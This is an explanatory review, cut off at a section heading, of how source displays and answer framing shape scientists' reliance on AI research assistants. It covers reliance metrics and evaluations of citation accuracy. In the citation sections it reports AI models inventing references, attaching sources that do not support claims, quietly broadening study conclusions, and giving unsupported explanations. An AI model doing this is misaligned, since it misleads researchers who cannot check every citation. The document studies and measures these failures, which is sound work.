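# Trust and calibration in AI research assistants: how source display and answer framing affect scientists' reliance

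## What a research assistant shows, and what it means to rely on it appropriately

An AI research assistant takes a scientific question in ordinary language and writes an answer with citations. It usually does this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves text from a collection of papers and a large language model (LLM) uses that text to write the answer. The scientist must then accept, reject or edit the answer, often with no independent way of knowing whether it is right. That decision depends on what the scientist already knows, what the designers chose to show beside the answer, and which parts of the process they opened to the user.

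### From a question to a cited answer

One user of Asta, the research assistant from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), asked how often to collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) gives this query as an example of a request for guidance on method. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the software behind Asta's literature summaries in enough detail to follow such a question from the text box to the finished report.

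Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its papers into passages, which developers call chunks, that it can retrieve and give to the model. Asta's passages are at most 480 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), end at the end of a sentence or section where possible, and overlap by about a sentence. In 2025 the index held 285.6 million passages from 11.7 million full-text papers. Where the cuts fall matters to readers because a passage is the obvious thing to show them as evidence. If a recommended sampling interval is in one passage and the remark that it applies only in the rainy season is in the next, a reader shown only the first would miss the restriction.

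In the second step, retrieval, an LLM rewrites the mosquito question in two forms, one to search more than 100 million abstracts by keyword and one to search the passages. It also extracts any limits on year, venue or field in the question. The passage search combines two scores. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means, so a passage about "trapping frequency" can match a question that never mentions traps. The other, BM25, is a standard measure of shared words. Asta's developers rescaled the BM25 score and gave it a weight of 0.4, with 0.6 for the embedding score. The searches return up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts.

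Designers can let the user decide what this search covers. Elicit, a commercial assistant with a corpus of more than 138 million papers, lets users confine a session to chosen collections or leave their saved library out of a question. Finer controls let the user pin a document to force it into the material the model reads, or remove it to keep it out.

A second, slower model then processes the question and each passage together and scores how well they match, and Asta keeps the best 50. The number of passages kept is an adjustable generation setting, like the choice of model or the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. AquiLLM, an assistant that researchers in Oregon and Los Angeles built for laboratories to run themselves, uses quite different values. *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports passages of 2,048 characters with an overlap of 384, and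 a search that takes 12 results by meaning and 12 by wording as its starting point. The person who installs AquiLLM can change all of these values, but an astronomer using it would have to ask that person.

Next the system assembles the text that the model will read. Asta groups the surviving passages by paper, adds each paper's abstract, and has an LLM copy out the sentences relevant to the question, dropping any paper that has none. It plans the report's sections and assigns the quotes to them. In AquiLLM, retrieved evidence shares limited space with the current conversation and stored memories of earlier ones, and Stark, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026), in a second *AquiLLM* paper, describe optional budgets that cap each share. A research group can also attach standing instructions to its collection, such as a checklist for processing data, which affect how the model uses the retrieved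 evidence. Two groups could therefore ask the same question of the same papers and get different answers, and the list of citations would not show why.

The model then writes the answer. Asta's developers at first restricted it to the extracted quotes, but when retrieval had gone badly, it discussed the quotes instead of answering the question. Singh and colleagues therefore changed the instructions so that the model may fill gaps from what it learned in training, but must cite such text as "LLM Memory". This label is part of answer framing, which is how an answer is worded and marked: its confidence, hedges, stated limits and breadth of claim.

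An answer's framing can mislead even when every source is genuine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of the field, says that a trustworthy synthesis should distinguish, among other things, direct observations, authors' interpretations, findings from a single laboratory, independent replications and the system's own conclusions. Fluent prose can easily blur these distinctions. In *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta*, Ai2's Wiggers (2026) describes a related fault, "quietly broadening a study's conclusions". For example, if one study in one city found weekly trapping sufficient, writing "weekly trapping is sufficient" makes a broader claim than the study supports.

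In the last step, Asta's model adds citations as it writes, and it may cite either the extracted quotes or the abstracts of other papers mentioned in those quotes. Citing those abstracts lets it credit a foundational paper that the search missed. It may also help explain a mismatch between the number of papers Asta lists as relevant and the number it cites. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, noticed this when they put ten questions about research metrics to Asta twice, four days apart. In the first run, Asta listed 30 relevant papers for a question on the h-index and cited 40 in the report. For a question on webometrics, it listed 25 and cited 8. The reference lists for identical questions also differed noticeably between the two runs.

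AquiLLM has a stricter rule that a citation may point only to a passage the search returned. This rules out invented references, but it doesn't establish that the passage backs the statement it is attached to (citation support), still less that the model used the passage in producing the statement (citation faithfulness).

### What the designer can put on the screen

At each step, the designer can display something or offer the user a control. The main options differ in how much work they leave to the user.

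| Design choice | What the user gets | What the user still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bare citation | Authors, title and a link | Whether the paper contains the claim at all, and where |
| Passage on click or hover | The text offered as evidence | Whether it backs the claim, and what the surrounding text would add |
| Full paper | Everything its authors wrote | The same, with far more reading |
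| Generated explanation | A model's account of how the source bears on the answer | Whether the explanation is itself right |
| Pinning and removing sources | Control over which documents the model reads | Which documents deserve to be there |
| Generation settings | Control over model, temperature, number of passages or effort | Which values suit the question |
| Worded or coloured confidence | A hedge, label or colour on a statement | Whether the mark follows the actual chance of error |

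Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who study how people check AI-extracted data, find several of these in commercial use. Search tools such as Perplexity and Google link to the full source, while Elicit shows retrieved passages. Products also combine them. Clicking a citation in Asta opens a card with the paper's title and authors and, in many cases, the excerpts used. In AquiLLM, it opens the document itself with the cited passage highlighted, so the reader can see the passage in context without having to search for it.

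Readers may not check the sources that an assistant displays. The twenty reports that Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa collected contained between 35 and 113 in-text citations each. At one minute per citation, which is optimistic for careful reading, the longest list would take nearly two hours to check. By Singh and colleagues' figures, Asta writes a report in about two and a half minutes.

Settings pose a separate problem because users need some idea of what they do. Elicit hides the technical values behind a single slider with five levels of effort, from Fastest to Smartest. The level determines how many sources its agent reads and how much it checks its own reasoning. According to the company, the middle and top levels usually reach the same headline conclusion, but the top level is better at finding contrary studies and flaws that qualify the result. The slider therefore affects whether readers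 learn of a weakness in a conclusion, often without changing the conclusion itself. Subscribers on the Basic plan get only the Fastest level.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

The terms for judging such designs are older than language models. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automation and named two opposite failures. Misuse is overreliance on a machine, which leads people to monitor it badly. Disuse is neglect or underuse of a machine, which they commonly traced to false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the machine.

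Both failures have happened in real operations. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the potential benefits. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, describes both cases, and much later work takes its definitions from it.

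Users rely on a research assistant appropriately when they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Some measures, including RAIR and RSR, also take into account what the user believed before seeing the answer.

None of these definitions includes trust. Lee and See's central point was that trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Drawing on social psychology, they link the two by arguing that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because reliance also depends on factors such as workload, time, perceived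 risk, the effort of using the machine, and the user's confidence in doing the job unaided.

A scientist can distrust an assistant and still use its answer. The deadline may be tonight, the scientist's own guess might be worse, or the answer may only need to suggest where to start reading. The scientist may also open the paper, find that the claim holds, and then use it, which is appropriate reliance with very little trust. The publisher Elsevier, which sells its own assistant, reports in *how deep is your deep research* that 84% of researchers use AI in their work and 22% trust it. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 62% use AI without trusting it.

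Lee and See use "calibration" to describe how well a person's trust matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They also distinguish resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. A user who thinks "this tool is right about 80% of the time" may be correct on average and still not know which answers are wrong. To help the user judge a single answer, trust has to rise and fall with how likely the system is to be right.

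Company advice tends to address only a tool's average reliability. Elicit says on a help page that the same question can get different answers because of software updates and randomness, some of it deliberate. It suggests thinking of the tool as a human assistant who can generally be relied on to be accurate. That may well be true, but it gives users no way to tell which answers are wrong.

Interfaces can also affect trust in ways unrelated to whether the answer is right. Lee and See cite work in which computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant people, while those that said "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive people. They also observe that people tend to trust automation when its workings are understandable and seem suited to the task. Elicit invites users to follow its agent's reasoning in real time, which might expose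 a bad search but might equally make it look diligent.

A rise or fall in trust is therefore not an improvement by itself. Suppose an assistant gives seven right answers in ten. A user who accepts everything makes seven good decisions. A warning that leads the user to reject one answer in five at random lowers the expected number to 6.2, because the user rejects 1.4 right answers and only 0.6 wrong ones. If a display instead leads the user to reject two of the three wrong answers and accept everything else, the number rises to nine. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true in published science, but it is unlikely in a first scan of the literature.

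One objection to judging reliance by outcomes at all is that checking takes time. Lee and See discuss the view that a good operator weighs the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure, so it can be sensible to rely on an imperfect machine and accept some errors. On that view, a scientist who skips a check on a minor point has not necessarily behaved badly if the answer turns out to be wrong, and copying an unread answer is not good behavior just because it happens to be right. The outcome definition is still much easier to measure, and it does record what ends up in the paper.

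### What is different about scientists

Scientists' expertise covers only part of what they ask these tools about. An entomologist who has run mosquito traps for a decade would probably spot an absurd sampling interval without opening a citation, but may have to take the answer largely on trust when asking which statistical model suits the counts.

The tools seem to draw people towards that second kind of question. Ai2's launch statement, *Asta* (2025), describes the assistant as especially suited to people who collaborate across disciplines or explore emerging topics. Requests for broad exploration and explanations of concepts are also among the most common in Asta's logs. The logs don't record what users already knew, so it is still an inference that scientists use such tools most where they know least.

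If the inference holds, a scientist might grow wary of an assistant within their specialty, where errors are easy to catch, yet go on accepting its answers outside it. In a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See describe, the system's errors similarly reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

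Someone new to a topic can often use displayed sources to check whether a passage says what the answer attributes to it. They will find it much harder to tell that the study was poor, that a better one contradicts it, or that three of the cited papers analyse the same group of patients. Software does not reliably catch these problems either. Elicit warns that its software summarises the findings of bad studies just as it does those of good ones.

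Scientists are also responsible for what they publish. Irons and colleagues point to policies in law that make the user of an AI tool responsible for the accuracy of its output, and to similar practices in research and healthcare. Elicit recommends its two highest effort levels for "Work you'll defend to someone else". Accountability gives scientists a reason to check the output, but they may still lack the time or background knowledge to do so.

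Scientists also get little feedback on an assistant's answers. In Lee and See's account, people adjust their trust as they watch a machine succeed and fail. An operator who hands a pump over to an automatic controller soon sees how it performs, but a scientist who accepts a wrong sentence about dengue traps may find out from a reviewer months later, or never. For most answers, the only early evidence of the assistant's accuracy comes from opening the sources.

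## How studies measure appropriate reliance

Experimenters can choose questions with known answers and count which of the AI's answers people accept, which scientists at work usually can't do. Many experiments still measure something easier than appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, all chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively, and found no agreed set of measures. The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of people's final decisions, which does not show whether people judged the advice well or simply followed it.

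### Trust questionnaires

Many trust questionnaires derive from one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, in which people rate 12 statements about a machine, such as "The system is deceptive". McGrath, Lack and colleagues cut it to three statements in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) and called the result the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). People rate from 1 to 7 how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it, and the score is the average of the three ratings.

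McGrath and colleagues tested the short scale on written stories about an assistant that recommends phone plans. Readers rated the assistant 2.66 on average if its last recommendation had turned out badly and 5.22 if it had turned out well. Their ratings also predicted whether they said they would follow the assistant. However, the readers had no real assistant to follow, and McGrath and colleagues caution that people do not always act on their intentions.

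The Trust in Explainable AI scale (TXAI) comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and draws partly on the 2000 questionnaire. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) used it without the statement "I am wary of the AI", because earlier work had found that the remaining items were more consistent with each other without it. Dropping the statement may lose useful information. A scientist might find an assistant generally dependable and still be wary of every number it reports, which seems sensible, but a trust-only score would miss that wariness. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), 1,485 people rated trustworthy and untrustworthy systems on the original questionnaire, and their answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single one. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but warn that the negative wording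 of some items could have caused the split.

Trust scores predict behaviour to some extent. In Irons and colleagues' study of people checking AI-extracted facts, trust in the AI correlated with accepting its answers at r = 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Trust in the supporting information had almost no correlation with acceptance (r = 0.06), so it matters which part of the system the questionnaire covers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a weaker link, r = 0.425, between a questionnaire score and following AI advice. In that study, people who used the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores, while those who used the AI's explanations tended to have higher ones. The direction of cause is unclear, since less trusting people may check more. But if reading evidence makes people warier, a display that succeeds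 in getting them to read it could lower trust scores and be mistaken for a failure.

### Acceptance, detection, edits and clicks

Researchers can also compare how many answers people accept with how many are right. Irons and colleagues made 70% of their answers right on average, so they used 70% acceptance as the benchmark. People who accept well over 70% must have accepted some wrong answers, but a rate of exactly 70% doesn't show whether people accepted the right ones. Someone who accepts all the right answers and no others will match the benchmark, but so will someone who accepts seven answers in ten at random and makes the right decision only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

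Accuracy on wrong answers alone, which is the share of wrong answers that users reject, measures over-reliance more directly. But a user who rejects everything scores 100%, so studies also need to report the share of right answers that users accept. In Raees and Papangelis's sample, 13 studies reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance, so at least 5 reported over-reliance but not under-reliance.

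Neither measure suits a task in which the user revises a draft. For that, Martin-Boyle and colleagues used edit distance, the number of words a person must add, delete or replace to turn the AI's draft into the final text:

**Reliance = 1 − (edit distance ÷ number of words in the longer text)**

The researchers excluded common words such as "the" from the reliance score but kept negations. A score of 1 means the user changed nothing. They acknowledge that the formula gives every edit the same weight, whatever it does to the meaning. Suppose a draft has 150 counted words and wrongly says that a treatment increased survival. Changing "increased" to "decreased" fixes the draft's most important error but only lowers the score to 0.993. A user who rewrites correct sentences to suit their own style will appear far less reliant.

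Clicks on sources are an even weaker measure of judgment. A click shows that someone opened a source, but not that they read it or understood how it bore on the claim. The lack of a click is just as ambiguous, because the user may already have known the answer. Excluding responses can also hide the behaviour of interest. Irons and colleagues dropped responses on articles where participants appeared not to have used the supporting information. This makes sense for comparing kinds of support, but it limits the results to people who looked, so they can't be used to estimate how many would look on their own.

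### RAIR and RSR

All of these measures leave out what the user believed before seeing the AI's answer. If a scientist ends up with a wrong answer that matches the AI's, the AI may have changed a correct belief or confirmed a mistaken one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish these cases by asking for an answer, showing the AI's advice and then asking again. They count only cases in which the user and the AI at first disagree and one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes.

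| User's first answer | AI's answer | User's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), are shares of these outcomes:

**RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)**

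**RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)**

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. To see why both are necessary, imagine two groups that answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each group gets 60 right unaided, and the AI gets 70 right. Group A then accepts nearly everything the AI says, while group B is more selective.

| | Group A | Group B |
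|---|---|---|
| User and AI both right (40 questions) | 40 right | 40 right |
| User wrong, AI right (30 questions) | 29 switch to right | 15 switch to right |
| User right, AI wrong (20 questions) | 2 stay right | 16 stay right |
| User and AI both wrong (10 questions) | 0 right | 0 right |
| **Final accuracy** | **71%** | **71%** |
| RAIR | 97% | 50% |
| RSR | 10% | 80% |

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these groups. Accuracy on only the 50 questions with initial disagreement, a measure defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), doesn't either, because it is 62% for both. Yet group A switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 18 times, and group B did so only 4 times. Group B was more cautious, but it also left 15 of its own mistakes uncorrected. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice.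 That ratio is 2.5 for group B but only about 1.07 for group A, which followed right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and average trust scores were nearly the same (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7).

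The high RSR without highlighting seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch, though Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. Those participants switched in 29.6% of the cases where switching would have helped and 28.1% of the cases where it would have hurt, a ratio of 1.05. With highlighting, the ratio was 1.27, which is better but still modest.

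Average appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often tends to raise the average. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

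RAIR and RSR ignore cases in which the user and the AI make the same mistake, although a scientist with a common misconception may most need a source display to correct it. They can also exclude much of the data. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 736 decisions by physicians, but only 48 counted towards RSR. Both measures suit questions with a single right answer, whereas a literature summary may contain nine sound claims and one bad one. Raees and Papangelis find measures for such generated text badly underexplored.

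### When a source display carries information

Users can distinguish right answers from wrong ones only if they have some evidence of which answers are more likely to be wrong. We can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event in light of new evidence, to work out when a display can help. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 80% of them are right. A citation that looks supportive appears on 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

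| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive-looking citation | 720 | 60 | 720 ÷ 780 = 92% |
| No such citation | 80 | 140 | 80 ÷ 220 = 36% |

The chance that an answer is right rises from 80% to about 92% when the user sees the citation and falls to about 36% when it is absent. The increase depends on how much more often the citation appears on right answers than on wrong ones. Here it appears three times as often, which triples the odds from 4:1 to 12:1. If it appeared on 90% of both right and wrong answers, the chance would stay at 80% whether or not the user saw it. The citation would then not help the user decide which answers to accept, though it could still make all of them look more credible.

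On 192 questions in Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question judged at least one citation supportive, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. These figures imply that a supportive citation accompanied 143 of 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of 24 wrong ones (46%). Supportive citations were a useful signal of correctness, but a weaker one than in the example, even with physicians reading them.

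The right response to a signal also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the 90% and 30% figures stay the same, an answer without a supportive-looking citation is still about 73% likely to be right, so checking such answers is more sensible than rejecting them all.

### Why planted errors may not predict real ones

Measuring over-reliance requires many wrong answers, and AI systems may not produce enough. Irons and colleagues found that all 15 answers their model extracted were accurate, so they prompted it to write plausible wrong answers and showed these to participants about 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but it was right on only half of the reviews they selected. Stronger models make fewer errors, so a user may see many good answers before a bad one. Because of this base rate problem, people may catch a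 different share of errors in an experiment than they would with a tool that errs at a different rate.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that combining reviewers' judgments often won't catch rare errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets. Pooling more people's judgments, which usually reduces errors, did not reduce the misses in that condition. If most reviewers overlook a rare error, taking a majority vote won't correct it.

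*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* tested how well people searched images for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a mock model. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall, but they were also more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter. After seeing many correct boxes, they had apparently stopped looking carefully at what was inside them.

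A more accurate assistant can leave fewer errors undetected even if users catch a smaller share of them. For example, if errors fall from 30 to 5 per 100 answers and the share users catch falls from 80% to 50%, the number they miss still falls from 6 to 2.5. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from research on diagnostic automation that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. The same users could therefore reject too many correct answers and still miss the rare wrong one.

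Planted errors may also differ in kind from the errors assistants make on their own. One wrong answer used by Irons and colleagues gave Alberta, Canada, as the location of a study that took place in Scotland. A reader with the right passage can catch that quickly. A summary that omits the conditions under which a result holds is much harder to catch, because every word in it may match the source. Participants in such experiments also know they are supposed to look for mistakes, whereas a scientist using an assistant is usually focused on another task.

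### What a good test needs

A good test uses answers the experimenter knows to be right or wrong. It should preferably include errors that real systems make and test more than one error rate. It also needs a comparison condition without the feature being tested, because a group that catches 70% of errors with a source display might have caught as many without it.

This procedure also requires users to answer before they see the AI's answer, which may change the behaviour under study. Someone who has already worked through a question may examine the AI's answer more critically. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", a family of techniques that make people think before accepting advice, among the interventions that improved reliance. However, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* found that requiring an independent assessment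 did not make oversight more effective. Adding a group that sees the AI's answer straight away would show whether asking for a first answer changes behaviour in a given study.

Finally, participants should care about the result, and most studies fall short here. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI. Schemmer and colleagues paid a bonus of 12 cents for each correct decision, or €1.92 for judging all 16 reviews correctly. Scientists probably care most about their own open questions, but no experimenter knows the answers to those in advance.

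## Tests of whether displayed sources support the answer

A source display can only be as informative as the sources it shows. Researchers can measure the quality of those sources without involving users, by collecting an assistant's answers and checking the citations.

Four different things can go wrong. Suppose an assistant recommends weekly mosquito trapping for dengue surveillance and cites one trial.

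| Failure | In the dengue example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference does not exist | No journal ever published the trial | Looking the paper up |
| The passage does not back the claim | The trial is real, but its authors never compared trapping intervals | Reading the passage |
| The passage backs the claim, but the model did not use it | The model picked up "weekly" in training and then attached a passage that agreed | Experiments on the model |
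| The answer leaves out contrary evidence | Another trial found that weekly trapping missed early outbreaks | Knowing the literature, or searching it again |

A reader with enough time can catch an invented reference or a passage that does not support the answer, but cannot tell from the screen alone whether the assistant used the sources it lists or left out a relevant study.

### References that do not exist

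In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The fabricated references often paired real authors with fictitious titles, so recognising an author's name did not show that a reference was real.

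Web search reduces the number of invented links but doesn't eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links cited by ten search-equipped models. They counted a link as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had never saved the page. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep-research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long reports after many searches. Some of these pages may have existed but never been archived.

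Software can fix most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But neither a link checker nor AquiLLM's ban on citing anything it has not retrieved tests whether the source supports the claim.

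Newer models are not reliably better at citing from memory. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 and 2026 on research mathematics without internet access. The share of fake references rose from 10.2% for DeepSeek R1 to 20.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but fell from 22.2% to 14.7% between two large Qwen models. The 2026 models also cited far more, so the number of fake references per response grew in every pair. One plausible explanation in the paper is that the newer models learned to cite with a search tool and kept citing without it.

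A low fabrication rate can also come from refusing to answer. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time. A scientist would usually prefer a refusal to an invented paper, but the rate across all responses doesn't show how far to trust the references the model does give.

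References to real papers often have wrong or missing details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that 46.1% of GPT-5's bibliography entries were correct in every field, compared with 53.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the errors were missing fields, which seldom mislead readers about the science.

### Passages that do not back the claim

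*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. Software tested whether each link opened, and a judging model checked whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence citing it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were on topic. Only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual check.

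GPT-5.4's links almost always opened, so a working link was no evidence that the page supported the answer. Of the pages it cited, 93.7% were on topic, but only 47.7% backed the facts. If every page that backed the facts was also on topic, knowing that a page is on topic raises the chance that it backs the facts only from 47.7% to 50.9% (47.7 ÷ 93.7). To learn more, the reader has to look for the specific fact on the page.

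Later versions of the same model did not consistently do better:

| Model family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 76.8% (4.5) | 54.2% (4.6) |
| Claude Sonnet | 51.8% (4.5) | 58.7% (4.6) |
| GPT-5 | 58.8% (5.2) | 47.7% (5.4) |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the factual check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a problem for products that offer deeper search as the more careful option.

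These figures may understate how well the sources support the answers. The software that extracted the citations applied each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a source could be marked as failing to support a sentence it was never meant to cover. Judging models also make mistakes. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o sentences from computer science papers along with the references those papers cited for them. GPT-4o accepted only 16–17% of these correct citations when it saw abstracts, and 36–38% when it saw full texts. Onweller and colleagues did review 50 to 100 of their own judge's decisions by hand, which should have revealed an error rate that high.

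CiteGuard is a tool that searches for the paper that best fits a sentence with a missing citation. With DeepSeek-R1 as its model, it found the paper originally cited 68.1% of the time, close to the human score of 69.2%, but with GPT-4o it scored only 45.1%. The human score is low partly because several papers can support the same sentence, and expert annotators often approved of CiteGuard's alternatives. With Kimi-K2, the tool scored 59.7% on the main test and 55.0% on excerpts from physics and mathematics, but only 28.3% on 20 biomedical excerpts, so a checker that works in some fields may fail in others.

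Human raters also found that many cited sources did not support the answer. Tan, Li and Gahegan (2026) compared their own claim-checking system, SciTrue, with two commercial ones on 60 scientific claims, using about 300 citations from each system. The source contained the cited statement, or an equivalent one, 74.8% of the time for GPT-4o-search-preview, 80.95% for Perplexity Sonar Pro and 96.7% for SciTrue. The commercial systems scored 54.8% and 51.4% for preserving the source's context and assumptions, while SciTrue scored 95.3%. A system would fail to preserve context if, for example, it presented a result from mice as if it held for people.

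SciTrue also runs on GPT-4o, so its lead over GPT-4o-search-preview probably comes more from its design than from a stronger model. It retrieves only scholarly papers and records the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. But its developers chose the evaluation criteria, and some of them, such as whether the source is an academic paper, favour a system designed to find such papers.

### Where support breaks down

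Assistants make far more errors when they combine sources than when they report on one. In the AquiLLM evaluation by Boscoe and colleagues, five astronomers asked the system ten questions up to three times each and rated the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. Faithfulness here meant staying grounded in the retrieved text, which is closer to citation support than to citation faithfulness. The system ran on a community-modified version of Qwen3.5-27B and searched 31 documents from the group's own field. The 141 responses averaged 3.80 overall, with an average of 4.17 for questions that asked for a fact and 2.97 for those that asked for a comparison.

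When comparing two models that predict redshift, a measure of how far away a galaxy is, AquiLLM reported a 2.4-fold gap in bias where the source supported a 1.2-fold gap. In another case, it first responded that it could not find how a certain brightness measure was computed, then gave an explanation that the documents did not support. One astronomer said that "when asked to reason across papers it fell apart". These errors occurred even though AquiLLM had a rule against citing anything it had not retrieved.

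The study was small. The astronomers belonged to one research group, had used AquiLLM for about a year and rated only their own responses, on a scale that didn't define each number. Low scores on comparisons could partly reflect stricter raters. But the astronomers knew the documents well, and they noticed wrong values and omitted qualifiers that a general reader would probably have missed.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found a similar pattern by tracing errors through three open-source deep-research systems, in which separate components search, take notes and write the report. Citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that were supported by their cited sources, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, which combines a frontier model with a small open one. It was 28.5% for MS-Agent, which uses three sizes of GPT-5, and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which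 runs on the much smaller gpt-oss-20b.

In AI-Q, 3.8% of the excerpts copied from a single document were faulty, usually because they had lost necessary context. The error rate was 62.0% for summaries that drew on several documents and 70.8% for the notes that the system then wrote from them. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with the original excerpts, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions, but this gain is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Still, the error rates differ enough to matter for interface design, since an excerpt copied from the paper is much safer evidence to show a user than a model's notes on it.

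Models also add material that none of the retrieved passages contain. In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) asked six models 90 popular programming questions and told them to answer from passages of a textbook, citing a page for every statement. They split each answer into clauses and measured what share of the clauses closely resembled one in the book. The median share was 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 33.3% for both sizes of Llama 3, 29.3% for Mixtral, 23.6% for Mistral and 22.2% for GPT-4o.

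Here the newer GPT model followed the book less closely than the older one, but that isn't always a fault. When the search missed a textbook's brief mention of an operator called *yourself*, smaller models wrongly answered that no such operator existed, while larger models usually got it right from memory. Without any retrieval, the models had a median adherence of 0% and still answered the questions correctly. Adherence therefore measures how much of an answer a reader could trace to the book, not how much of it is true.

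### Sources the model did not use

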